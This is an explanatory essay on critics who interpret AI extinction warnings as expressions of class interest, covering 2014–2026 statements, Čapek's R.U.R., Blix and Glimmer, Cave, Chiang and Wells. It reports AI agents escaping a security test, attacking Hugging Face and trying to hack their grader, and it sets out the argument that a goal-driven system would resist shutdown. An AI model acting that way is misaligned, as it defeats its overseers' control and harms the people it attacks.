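# Elite warnings of AI extinction read as class interest: the critics, the replies and the evidence

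## The warnings, and the charge that they serve the powerful

Since about 2014, well-known technologists and, later, the heads of the largest AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control of the future. They mean a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some critics think these warnings reveal more about the people who issue them than about machines. Depending on the critic, the warnings express a ruling class's fear of the people below it, help that class stay in power, or help it make money. Others treat the warnings as claims about machines, to be judged on the evidence about machines.

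The two camps often argue about different things, partly because "the warnings" covers a dozen years of quite different statements, and partly because the charge against them combines three separate charges.

### The warnings since 2014

In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said at MIT that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and likened building it to summoning a demon. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Neither man ran an AI company then, but in 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit. Kenan Malik's *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (2024) describes its founders as Silicon Valley heavyweights who feared what AI might do.

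In March 2023 Musk and others signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. But most critics target a one-sentence text published two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, an American non-profit, kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice their concern about the most severe risks.

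Three chief executives of leading laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Why We Fear AI* (Blix and Glimmer, 2025), a book that interprets fears of AI through class, also lists academics, billionaires, former presidents, astronauts and at least two people who have since won a Nobel Prize among the signers. The signers were prominent, but a university professor's economic position is rather different from that of a company head.

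Later statements drew a wider range of supporters. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

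The company heads also kept warning, in a more guarded tone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) set out the risks he expected and told readers to avoid "doomerism", which for him included thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He also named AI companies as a tier of risk, just after authoritarian governments. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he wrote that these companies control the data centers and the best models, and that some of them have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

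In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for building AI applications. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw a real risk that, once machines do the research, AI progress "accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

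The employees who signed include Amodei, several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the letter and counted this omission among its clever choices, because people could sign without committing themselves to any particular view of the danger. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, was blunter in a comment quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*: "The world is locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion."

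In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The blogger Rod Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue what people intend), agreed with Coxon and put his own estimate of the risk above 10 percent within ten years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

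Amodei's own essay followed on 12 September. Two things had changed his mind, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained: AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm could do. A more capable swarm with the same flaws might, in six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

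1. Outside evaluators with employee-like access at every leading company.
2. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries.
3. Coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Altman publicly agreed and promised the same for OpenAI, as Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026) reported.

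More warnings followed in the autumn. In October, 463 experts from 34 countries called on developers to keep AI models with hacking abilities off the internet by default, in a letter about containment failures, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covers a November post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control to a machine "1,000 times smarter" than they are. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's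 control over its future.

The warnings have changed since 2023, which critics don't always notice. That year the company heads signed a sentence that used the word "extinction". In 2026 they mostly wrote about control and pace, while researchers, including one who was leaving his job, spoke of everybody dying. A warning of permanent loss of control is still an extinction warning in the broad sense, which covers killing humanity or permanently disempowering it. But a criticism of the 2023 sentence doesn't automatically apply to a proposal for embedded evaluators.

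### How the extinction argument runs

The argument behind the warnings is older than the companies, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument starts with a system that is very good at finding ways to reach a goal. Its makers can't write down everything they care about, so they train it on a measurable stand-in, such as a score. The system then pursues the stand-in even where it differs from what they wanted. Whatever the goal is, having money and computing power and staying switched on usually help the system reach it. If a machine is scored on the number of paperclips it has made, makes a thousand a day and is due for shutdown tonight, any plan that delays the shutdown by a day scores a thousand higher. Nobody has to build in a wish to survive or a hatred of people. If the machine is also far better than humans at planning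 and hacking, they may be unable to stop it once they notice, and it may take resources they need to live.

In the familiar fable, a machine ends up turning more or less the whole Earth into paperclips. Blix and Glimmer think the fable attributes to the machine a boundless drive that really belongs to profit-seeking companies. Its defenders would point to the Hugging Face attack, where, as Amodei describes it, the agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. That is a small real case of a system pursuing its score in a way its makers did not want. It supports the first step of the argument and perhaps some of the second. It is little evidence of whether such a system could defeat all human efforts to stop it, which is what much of the disagreement is about. Malik, writing in March 2024, thought superintelligent machines were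 a long way off and saw no prospect of the chatbots of the time wiping anyone out. He wrote before agents could do what they did in July 2026, so his confidence about the technology now looks weaker than his argument about power, which doesn't depend on it.

### Class interest and ideology critique

A class interest is what a group gains or loses because of its place in the economy. Blix and Glimmer divide people into owners, whose assets bring in more assets, and those who work for the owners for a wage. On this view, a chatbot that can do a clerk's job could threaten the clerk's wage while increasing the shareholder's wealth.

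Ideology critique explains a belief by the social position it protects or expresses, rather than by the reasons people give for it. For example, the usual case for an upper house such as the United States Senate is that it slows down rash laws. An ideology critic would ask who wanted the laws slowed down, and would point to James Madison, who told the Constitutional Convention that the government's purpose was "to protect the minority of the opulent against the majority" and saw the Senate as the means. A writer in The Nation cites Madison in an attack on the 2023 statement, and also quotes his worry that people who labor under hardship might come to outnumber the comfortable and, with equal votes, take power.

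Madison said this himself, which is unusually strong evidence for an ideology critique. The critique explains why propertied men liked the idea of an upper house. An upper house may still slow down rash laws, but whether it does needs separate evidence.

### Three claims that need different evidence

No AI executive is known to have spoken about extinction quite as Madison did, so critics have to rely on less direct evidence. Which evidence is relevant depends on exactly what they claim.

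The expression claim is that the warnings express the fears of a ruling class, such as fear of revolt, as a story about machines. The speakers may be entirely sincere and unaware of this. Evidence for the claim would have to connect the fear to class position. For example, owners might fear something different from what workers fear, the fear might grow when labor unrest grows, or the story might include details that fit a rebellion of servants but are unnecessary to the technical argument. This is the hardest of the claims to test. Blix and Glimmer allow that the same myth may ring true to different people for different reasons. That seems plausible, but then a survey in which workers fear extinction as much as billionaires do would not refute them, and it is not obvious what survey would.

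The function claim holds that the warnings protect the powerful, whatever the speakers intend. To test it, one would look at which rules passed after the warnings, which companies could afford to comply, and whether the public gained or lost a say. One outcome to look for is regulatory capture, where rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve its leading firms. It is hard to tell whether the warnings caused such outcomes, because big companies might have done just as well if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

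The motive claim is that the speakers issue the warnings to gain money, favorable rules or freedom from scrutiny. Because this is a claim about particular people's motives, the useful evidence is private correspondence, lobbying that contradicts the public message, what speakers do when a warning would hurt their interests, and whether people with nothing to sell give the same warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) remarks that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic did list its shares on 19 November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The listing is some evidence for the motive claim, but less than it seems, because Amodei's stated view is that a careful company has to succeed commercially or leave the field to worse ones, and a man who believed that would want the money too.

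Any of the three can be true without the others. Karpf himself accepts function without motive. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but also that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic. Motive without function is just as possible, since a company could talk up the danger to win lenient rules and instead frighten legislators into harsher ones. After Wang's post in November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams, and it is hard to see which company would have wanted that. Expression could also occur alone. A retired engineer with no shares and no audience, who grew up on stories of rebellious robots, might fear AI entirely because of an old anxiety about servants, and his fear might do nothing for anyone's profits.

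A selfish motive also doesn't require a lie. The satirist therandomarchivist (2026), in *We Did Warn You*, suspects that the executives are genuinely afraid and also want future generations to remember how worried they were.

Critics often shift from one claim to another. Malik's essay is titled "Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology" on his own site, which is the expression claim. The *Observer* ran it under a headline about tech giants "inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny", which is the motive claim. Much of the essay is closer to the function claim, that talk of danger takes a technology out of democratic control. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat", and in the same post he calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. The writer in The Nation attributes the warnings first to a marketing strategy, then to the protection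 of established firms, and then to a contempt for democracy that goes back to the founding of the United States.

All of these claims could be true at once, but evidence for one then gets credited to the next. A lobbying record can show that a company wanted a certain law, but not whether its chief executive imagines an uprising. If the chief executive turns out to be sincere, that answers the claim about motive but neither of the others. Blix and Glimmer are more careful here than most. They grant that fear sells AI, then ask why the story also grips people who have nothing to sell, which marketing can't easily explain.

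The boldest version of the charge would be that the warnings are meant to persuade people that revolt is dangerous or futile. Few critics say that outright. Most hold either that the warnings express a fear of revolt or that they keep the public out of decisions about the technology. Neither claim implies the boldest one, since a story about machines can express a fear of revolt without discouraging anyone from revolting, and a company can exclude the public without thinking about revolt at all.

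## The machine uprising read as a workers' revolt

The critics who think the warnings express a fear of revolt have some historical support, because the word "robot" comes from a play about workers who rise up and kill their employers. The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, three years after the Russian Revolution, and it opened in Prague in January 1921. In the play, a company manufactures artificial laborers and sells them worldwide. Their name comes from *robota*, the forced labor of serfs, and goes back to a Slavic root that means "slave", according to Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*. The factory makes the Robots chemically, out of something like flesh rather than metal, and in the early productions they looked much like people.

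### The play and its audiences

Harry Domin, who manages the factory, expects the Robots to abolish poverty and free everyone from work. Human workers are the first to suffer. Workmen in America smash the Robots, which are then given guns to use against them. Governments later buy Robots as soldiers, and human births stop. The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, and the governments want more Robots for their armies. When Domin's wife, Helena, asks whether anybody has demanded a halt, the company scientist Dr. Gall answers that no one has the courage.

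Helena pities the Robots and has talked Gall into making a few hundred of them more human. One of these, Radius, who works in the library, smashes some statues, refuses to go on working and asks to be sent to the stamping mill, where the company grinds up defective Robots. He tells Helena that people only give orders, while Robots can do everything. He says he wants no master, then that he wants to be master over people.

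Soon an organization of Robots in Le Havre calls on Robots everywhere to kill all mankind, save the factories and railways, and then go back to work. Domin, who doesn't yet know how far the revolt has spread, plans to divide the workforce by building a factory in every country to make "National Robots" of different colors and languages, who will hate one another for ages to come and leave humanity safe. Before he can, the Robots storm the house and spare only the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands. "By gaining possession of the factory we have become masters of everything," Radius proclaims in the translation that Jordan quotes. One English stage edition lacks this line, and Radius announces only the fall of man and the rule of the Robots.

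Čapek made the parallel with a workers' revolt fairly plain. He gave his Robots a manifesto and a Central Committee, and gave their managers a plan to set workers against each other by nationality. His own account of the play was a little different. He told the London *Saturday Review* that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", a line that would fit in one of the open letters of 2026. But in a letter about the ending he worried that somebody might one day lead "the ignorant mass man against the world and God". He seems to have feared both runaway science and the crowd, though he was a small-town doctor's son who wrote for newspapers and owned no factory.

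The labor historian Tobias Higbie (2012), in *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, went through mostly American reviews, readers' letters and union journals from the 1920s and 1930s and found that audiences divided roughly by class over what the revolt meant. Mainstream reviewers sided with the humans, while labor writers usually identified with the Robots to some degree.

John Corbin of the *New York Times* thought Čapek's play dramatized the themes of *The Revolt Against Civilization*, a 1922 bestseller in which Lothrop Stoddard attributed revolutions to inferior people's hatred of their superiors. Robert Allerton Parker, in the *Independent*, saw the Robots as a proletariat that might swamp the finer things in life by force of numbers. He complained that they couldn't reproduce, because he thought the real proletariat was a menace for how fast it multiplied. William Perlman, a reader in Brooklyn, blamed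 charity. He wrote that employers tell workers not to think, that other people then build them libraries, and that the Russian Revolution showed where a little knowledge leads.

The labor press enjoyed the play more. Rosa Knuuti, writing for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, took the "people" whom the Robots kill to mean the ruling class. The electrical workers' journal told its members that the Robots had formed a union and taken over the world. *Labor Age* magazine's reviewer found the play effective as a warning to capitalism but weak on how workers should govern after winning. Victor Olander, a union official in Illinois, used the plot in speeches to scold the unions for neglecting the unskilled men in the automated shops and letting "a sort of robot" grow up among them.

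These reviews are probably the best evidence for the expression claim. Comfortable reviewers watched a play in which artificial beings exterminate humanity, and they wrote about the proletariat. But Čapek had written workers into the play, so a critic of today's warnings has to show that those warnings are also about workers.

Higbie's account of later robots makes that reading harder to support. In the New York production of 1929 the Robots wore riveted helmets, and by the early 1930s advertisements and cartoons showed the robot as a machine. American workers now feared that it would take their jobs. In 1931 the musicians' union campaigned against the "Robot", the recorded music that was replacing live players in movie theaters. The *New York Times* remarked in 1933 that the word had once described men reduced to machines and now described machines raised almost to the level of men. Higbie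 attributes the change both to labor writers, who had some success in refuting the picture of workers as a mindless mass, and to business, which had the power to change how people imagined industrial work. He finds that in most robot stories since then, work has become part of the background or disappeared.

So someone who grew up on the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity, learned a version of the machine uprising that no longer involved workers. A critic can answer that people kept the fear after forgetting what it was originally about. That does happen with stories, but the reviews of 1922 can't show that it happened with this one.

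### What Blix and Glimmer claim

Blix and Glimmer try to supply the missing connection, starting with profit and leaving revolt for later. Their model is the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants brooms to carry water and then can't make them stop. They think oil companies are in a similar position. A chief executive whose company makes less profit than the market expects is soon replaced by someone who will make more, so the people in charge are not free to want anything else. An oil well is a tool that can extract oil, but when it is also capital, it has to. Capital therefore behaves as though it had a will, even though that will belongs to no particular person.

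Blix and Glimmer take from the cultural critic Mark Fisher the point that people find it very hard to imagine a will with no person behind it. They add a point from the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, that people who read fluent text can't help supposing somebody meant it, even when a program produced it. When a company builds a machine that talks, its users look for a person behind the words and also half sense an impersonal will behind the company's behavior. They combine the two and imagine a machine that, like capital, wants more without limit. Blix and Glimmer offer this as "a suspicion" about what superintelligence stories are often about, and it leads them to their reading of the paperclip fable.

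People may experience the drive for profit differently depending on their class. A chief executive may feel it as his own ambition. An AI researcher who wonders whether she will lose her job for talking about risks may feel it as a threat to her independence. Someone in a menial, closely supervised job may feel it as the opposite of freedom. The same story about an unstoppable machine could make each of them afraid of something different.

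The publisher's description of Blix and Glimmer's book gives a much sharper version, which is the expression claim in its purest form. According to the description, an AI uprising is about alienation for the working class, in which the tools that workers made come back as an alien power over them, and about revolution for the ruling class, in which the labor it controls sets itself free.

But it is a poor guide to the book. The introduction and first chapter, where Blix and Glimmer set out their approach, contain nothing about owners who fear a revolt. In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, a review for the left-wing magazine *Cosmonaut*, Nicolas Villarreal (2025) reports that they mention lower-class uprisings only "in a brief aside". He takes their main answer to be that professionals and managers justify their position by their intelligence, and fear a technology that could drag them down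 to everyone else's level.

The passage he quotes in support describes an Amazon warehouse where an AI system watches workers called stowers put goods on shelves and classifies whether they have done it correctly. Watching ranks above stowing in the hierarchy, yet Amazon automated the watching first because it was easier. A stower has to know the rules the watcher applies and also handle the goods. So the higher job needs less of the intelligence that supposedly justifies high rank. Blix and Glimmer say that the frightening machine, the one that recalls Skynet, is the watcher rather than a stowing robot. They conclude that people near the top of the hierarchy find the idea of living like the people at the bottom "as scary as the thought of death".

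That is a fear of demotion rather than revolt. The machine stands for the worker in a revolt, the boss in the warehouse and the company in the paperclip fable. One culture can hold all three fears at once, but a critic who wants to explain why Elon Musk in particular worries about extinction has to choose among them. The warehouse passage explains his worry poorly, because he faces no prospect of working under a warehouse camera. It fits a middle manager or a software engineer much better.

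Villarreal doubts that the warehouse claim is true. He suggests reading the comments under any video from Boston Dynamics, which builds walking robots, where plenty of people seem alarmed by a machine that can only run and jump. He thinks people fear general abilities that any agent could use for any purpose, and so find a robot more frightening as it becomes more dexterous. YouTube comments are weak evidence, but in that passage Blix and Glimmer support their own claim only by appealing to what reminds "us" of Skynet.

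His explanation poses a problem for the revolt reading. He says ruling classes fear uprisings because human abilities are so broad that the people below could replace the people above. If he is right, a machine with equally broad abilities would be dangerous for much the same reason. The rebellious machine might then resemble the rebellious worker because both really do have such abilities, and fear of the machine would not have to be a disguised fear of the worker.

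### Rank, projection and the wish for control

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, traces the fear of demotion back through a long history. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) argues that powerful people have for centuries used intelligence to justify their rule. Aristotle held that those who possess reason are natural masters and those who lack it are natural slaves. European colonizers used a similar argument to justify taking land from peoples they judged mentally inferior. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", claimed that the poor were poor because they were less able. Lewis Terman, who published the Stanford-Binet intelligence test in 1916, expected it to confirm that educated white men deserved their place at the top.

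If a superintelligent machine existed, this argument would count against the people who have relied on it. According to Cave, they would have to either hand over their position to the machine or give up the principle that justified it. He suggests that people outside the elite might worry less because they already live under others who claim to be superior.

Čapek's play fits this reading rather well. In their manifesto, the Robots declare that they are stronger and more intelligent than man and that man is their parasite. Domin, besieged in his house, confesses that he wanted to turn all of mankind into an aristocracy living off millions of mechanical slaves. The Robots accept his idea of an aristocracy but think they should be the aristocrats.

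Cave's account also suggests why the extinction argument's step from "very intelligent" to "in charge" feels so natural that people may not check it, even though many very intelligent people are not in charge of anything. The argument, however, rests on the claim that a machine far better than people at planning and hacking could defeat their attempts to stop it. That claim is about abilities, and it doesn't require the clever to have a right to rule. Cave doesn't try to settle whether it is true, and claims only that the history makes the fear easier to understand.

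He borrows one observation from Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of AI. In June 2016 she wrote in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that the best-known warnings distracted from discrimination by existing systems. Her most quoted remark, in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, was that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and perhaps for them the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She was joking that these men have no other predators. Her description of the loudest voices was fair enough in 2016, but it fits less well now that a teachers' union and an actors' union have endorsed a declaration about keeping humans in charge of AI. The remark was also a tentative aside in an article about something else.

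The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suspects instead that technology executives are afraid of a machine that behaves as they do. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) observes that a superintelligence could take almost any form, such as a kindly genie or a mathematician whose theorems nobody can follow. But Silicon Valley imagines one that grows exponentially, destroys its competitors and pays no attention to the consequences, which is roughly what a startup hopes to do. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his phrase that the capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

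Chiang later widened the point. In a podcast interview reported in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. Blix and Glimmer quote a version of this remark and point out that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is much likelier to use the technology than to have someone use it against him. So if Chiang is right, Schmidt and a dock worker must fear different things.

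The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He treats Chiang's essay as an argument from projection, the idea that people attribute to others what they would rather not see in themselves. Alexander compares it to someone who notices that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, concludes that stars are the real fusion plants, and infers that nobody will ever build one. A likeness between companies and runaway machines is no reason to think the machines won't exist, and Chiang's argument is weaker still if the two behave alike because both pursue a narrow target very effectively.

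He is right about the inference, but Chiang doesn't rely on it alone. In his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, he argued on technical grounds that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs keep designing better programs, becomes less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. That is a claim about machines, and someone could disprove it. The 2017 essay explains why executives might picture the danger in a particular way, which is worth knowing whether or not the danger is real.

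The likeness can even be a reason to worry more. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an article in a socialist magazine, responds to the common suggestion that people could just unplug a dangerous AI. It argues that a system capable of endangering everyone would probably be worth more than anything else in the world by then, and that the New York Stock Exchange might be easier to unplug. The shareholders in Čapek's play had a similar financial motive. Someone who accepts everything Blix and Glimmer write about the drive for profit could reasonably conclude that companies will build the dangerous machine and refuse to switch it off.

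The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom also connects AI with the anxieties of the rich. Wilkins (2025), in *Professor Warns That the Wealthy Are Trying to Use AI*, quotes her as saying that the "promise of an AI future" is really "a collective anxiety that wealthy people have" about how well they will be able to control everyone else. She was talking about the promise of AI rather than the extinction warnings, though critics of the warnings could easily borrow her remark. On her account, the wealthy turn to AI because people are hard to control. Domin does the same, and assures Helena that bolts and screws would rebel sooner than his Robots. An owner who hoped for such control would have every reason to believe the machines obedient and to tell customers so. A further argument is needed to explain why an owner would announce in public that the machines may kill everybody.

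### An extinction argument without a rebel

The most direct reply to the revolt reading is that the extinction argument, as the warners give it, contains no revolt. Radius hates his masters and wants to take their place. He has spent years reading in the library and has concluded that "slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings." The paperclip machine has no grievance and no desire for freedom. It goes wrong because it pursues the target its makers gave it.

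The extinction argument, unlike the plot of *R.U.R.*, does not depend on the machines being servants. On this argument, a machine that had never taken an order would be just as dangerous, provided that it had a goal, was good enough at pursuing it, and found people in the way. If the argument were really a disguised memory of rebellious servants, we would expect at least one step to make sense only for servants, and it is hard to point to one. Shutdown comes closest, since masters do punish disobedience with death. But in the argument the machine resists shutdown because it can't make paperclips once it is switched off, which is true whether or not anyone owns it.

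Čapek's characters have a version of this dispute while the Robots surround the house. Gall confesses that he changed the Robots' "irritability", and believes they revolted because they have come to hate everything human. Busman, who handles the company's money, calculates that Gall altered only a few hundred Robots, about one in every million, so his changes are "of no consequence whatsoever". Busman thinks they were ruined by the sheer number of Robots. Everyone kept making more of something stronger than themselves because customers kept ordering it. "It's the demand that controls the output," he tells Domin. His explanation doesn't depend on the Robots having a grievance, and it sounds much like what AI executives now say about their race to build AI.

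A defender of the revolt reading can also draw on the play. The manifesto orders the Robots to return to work once they have killed everyone, and they do. A year later they have dug up a billion tons of coal, nine million spindles are running day and night, and there is no room left to store the goods. Alquist asks whom they made it all for. They thought it was for future generations, but they can't make any more Robots. This is roughly the paperclip fable, some eighty years early and in the same play as the uprising. One could take it as a sign that the fear of revolt and the fear of runaway production were the same fear from the start, and that an owner who sees workers only as output will imagine even their revolt as overproduction. One could also think that Čapek noticed two dangers, mistreated servants and production without a purpose, and that today's warners are worried about the second.

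Villarreal, himself a critic of the AI companies, also complains that Blix and Glimmer's book never takes seriously the reasoning of people who warn about runaway AI, although these people have explained in many essays and videos why they expect machines to get out of control. A reader could finish the book without learning why these people think a machine would resist being switched off. This omission matters even in an interpretation, because anyone who says that a belief expresses a class position should first show that the believer's own reasons don't account for it.

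He also disputes where the belief came from. He says it began almost twenty years ago among socially isolated teenagers who liked science and met on internet forums such as LessWrong, a site for discussing rationality and AI. They employed nobody, so they had no workforce to fear. This account is simplified, since Nick Bostrom was an Oxford professor when he wrote *Superintelligence*, but it is still a problem for anyone who traces the idea to employers' fears.

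Critics can fall back on the narrower claim that class explains who *adopted* the idea. Billionaires ignore nearly all of the thousands of odd theories that circulate on internet forums, so perhaps they took up this one because it matched something they already feared. That is plausible, and a better claim than the original. But it explains only why the argument gained rich supporters, and critics who make it concede that people with no stake in the matter worked out the argument for reasons of their own.

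The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 makes the critic's job even harder, because it actually happened, and until then the critic had only fears and stories to interpret. Agents that try to hack the grader do look a little like workers cheating the foreman, but an account of why rich men imagine their servants rebelling can't explain why a swarm of programs broke out of a security test.

A fear that comes from class position can still be well founded. The French planters of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, feared a slave revolt because they owned slaves, and in 1791 the people they had enslaved did revolt.

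### Religion and the bomb as rival explanations

If the warnings do express something older than the technical argument, it could be a fear of revolt, but it could also be religious. Christians were expecting the end of the world long before there were factories. Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon, and Dario Amodei has warned against thinking about the risk in a quasi-religious way. Čapek's play also allows a religious reading. When Helena's old servant, Nana, learns that no more children are being born, she calls it a punishment and the end of the world. Alquist prays for God to destroy the work of Domin and of everyone else who has gone astray.

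Religion explains better than class does why the people who talk about extinction often talk about paradise as well. Blix and Glimmer quote Sam Altman telling a venture capital conference in 2023 that the best case was so good that he would sound crazy describing it, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Religious prophecies often foretell heaven or hell, coming soon and for everyone at once. A master who fears his servants doesn't usually expect paradise from them if things go well. A defender of the revolt reading might answer that owners do expect paradise from obedient machines, as Domin does.

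The story also has a more recent source in the fear of nuclear war. Blix and Glimmer open their introduction with the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who wrote that the experience of the twentieth century had taught people to live in expectation of apocalypse. They describe the picture that *Time* magazine ran with an essay on AI doom, a circuit diagram that grows upward into a mushroom cloud. The 2023 statement put AI beside nuclear war. Anyone who has lived with nuclear weapons already knows that a technology can threaten everybody, and can believe the same of AI without a buried memory of a slave revolt. Engineers and cashiers share that experience, which might help explain why the story grips people who have nothing to sell.

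The religious reading shares the class reading's main weakness, because it explains why people might find the story compelling but not whether the story is true. The two readings also compete for the same evidence. Each additional old fear that fits the warnings about as well as a workers' revolt does makes that fit weaker evidence for the class reading.

### What could count against the reading

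Together, the critics are even harder to refute than Blix and Glimmer alone. The machine can stand for the worker, the boss or the company, and one of the three will probably match whatever an executive fears. A critic can even treat the missing grievance as evidence by saying that the owners have repressed it, and then no statement by a warner could count against the reading.

Some versions of this reading can be tested. Surveys can check Cave's suggestion that people outside the elite might worry less about superintelligence, and they can check Crawford's remark in the same way. Both would look weaker if poorer people turned out to fear extinction as much as rich people do.

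If fear of revolt drives the fear of machines, the fear of machines should grow when workers are restless. The early 1920s seem to fit, since reviewers saw strikers and Bolsheviks in the Robots at a time of strikes and revolution. But the 1930s were also a decade of great strikes in the United States. In the winter of 1936 to 1937, auto workers in Flint, Michigan, occupied General Motors plants, which is about as close as American labor has come to taking over the factory. By Higbie's account, those were the years in which the robot came to represent unemployment instead of revolt. The old meaning hadn't entirely disappeared. In 1936 *The Nation* headlined an article about newly assertive company unions in the steel industry "Steel Robots that Came Alive". Still, the general trend was the opposite of what the theory predicts. This is a rough test, since plays and advertisements are not a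 record of what steel executives feared.

The timing of the recent warnings doesn't match labor unrest very well either. The pause letter of March 2023 appeared within weeks of GPT-4, and the employees' letter of July 2026 within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023, partly over AI, and the extinction statement came out during the writers' strike, but it seems unlikely that the strike prompted it.

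A better test would look at what people picture when they are afraid, because that is what Blix and Glimmer's claim is about. A researcher could ask shareholders, engineers and warehouse workers to describe in their own words how an AI catastrophe would unfold, then have other people sort the answers without knowing who gave them. If Blix and Glimmer are right, owners should talk about disobedience and ingratitude, and workers about bosses and machines that order them around. If the sorters couldn't tell the shareholders from the warehouse workers, the claim that class determines what people fear about AI would be hard to defend.

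## Danger as a reason to leave control to a few

The function claim doesn't depend on what people imagine when they fear AI, and it can hold even if the warnings are right about AI. If one malicious user could do terrible harm with a technology, nobody can safely give it to everyone, so somebody has to keep it and decide who else may use it. The companies that built the AI models already have them. The danger also gives these companies a reason for secrecy, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how great the danger is or what the companies do with the models. If the technology is as powerful as the warnings imply, these companies may soon be too strong for anyone to take it back.

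This argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, so it is harder to dismiss than a charge of cynical marketing. Malik set out much of it in March 2024, using a novel from 1914.

### King Egbert's world government

In *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) imagined atomic bombs about three decades before anyone built one. By the spring of 1959 in the novel, these bombs are burning in nearly two hundred places, most of the world's capitals are on fire, and any band of fanatics can start more fires. A French ambassador named Leblanc gathers ninety-three monarchs, presidents, ministers, journalists and scientists on a meadow above Lake Maggiore. They proclaim a world republic and set out to seize all the Carolinum, the explosive element, and every plant that makes it.

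King Egbert of England explains the plan beforehand to his secretary, Firmin. When Firmin asks whether there will be an election, the king replies, "Why should there be?" Firmin mentions the consent of the governed, and Egbert answers that they "will show their consent by silence". He is certain that most people don't want to be bothered with such things. He says that anyone interested can join in somehow and "that's quite enough in the way of democracy", though there may be more later, "when things don't matter".

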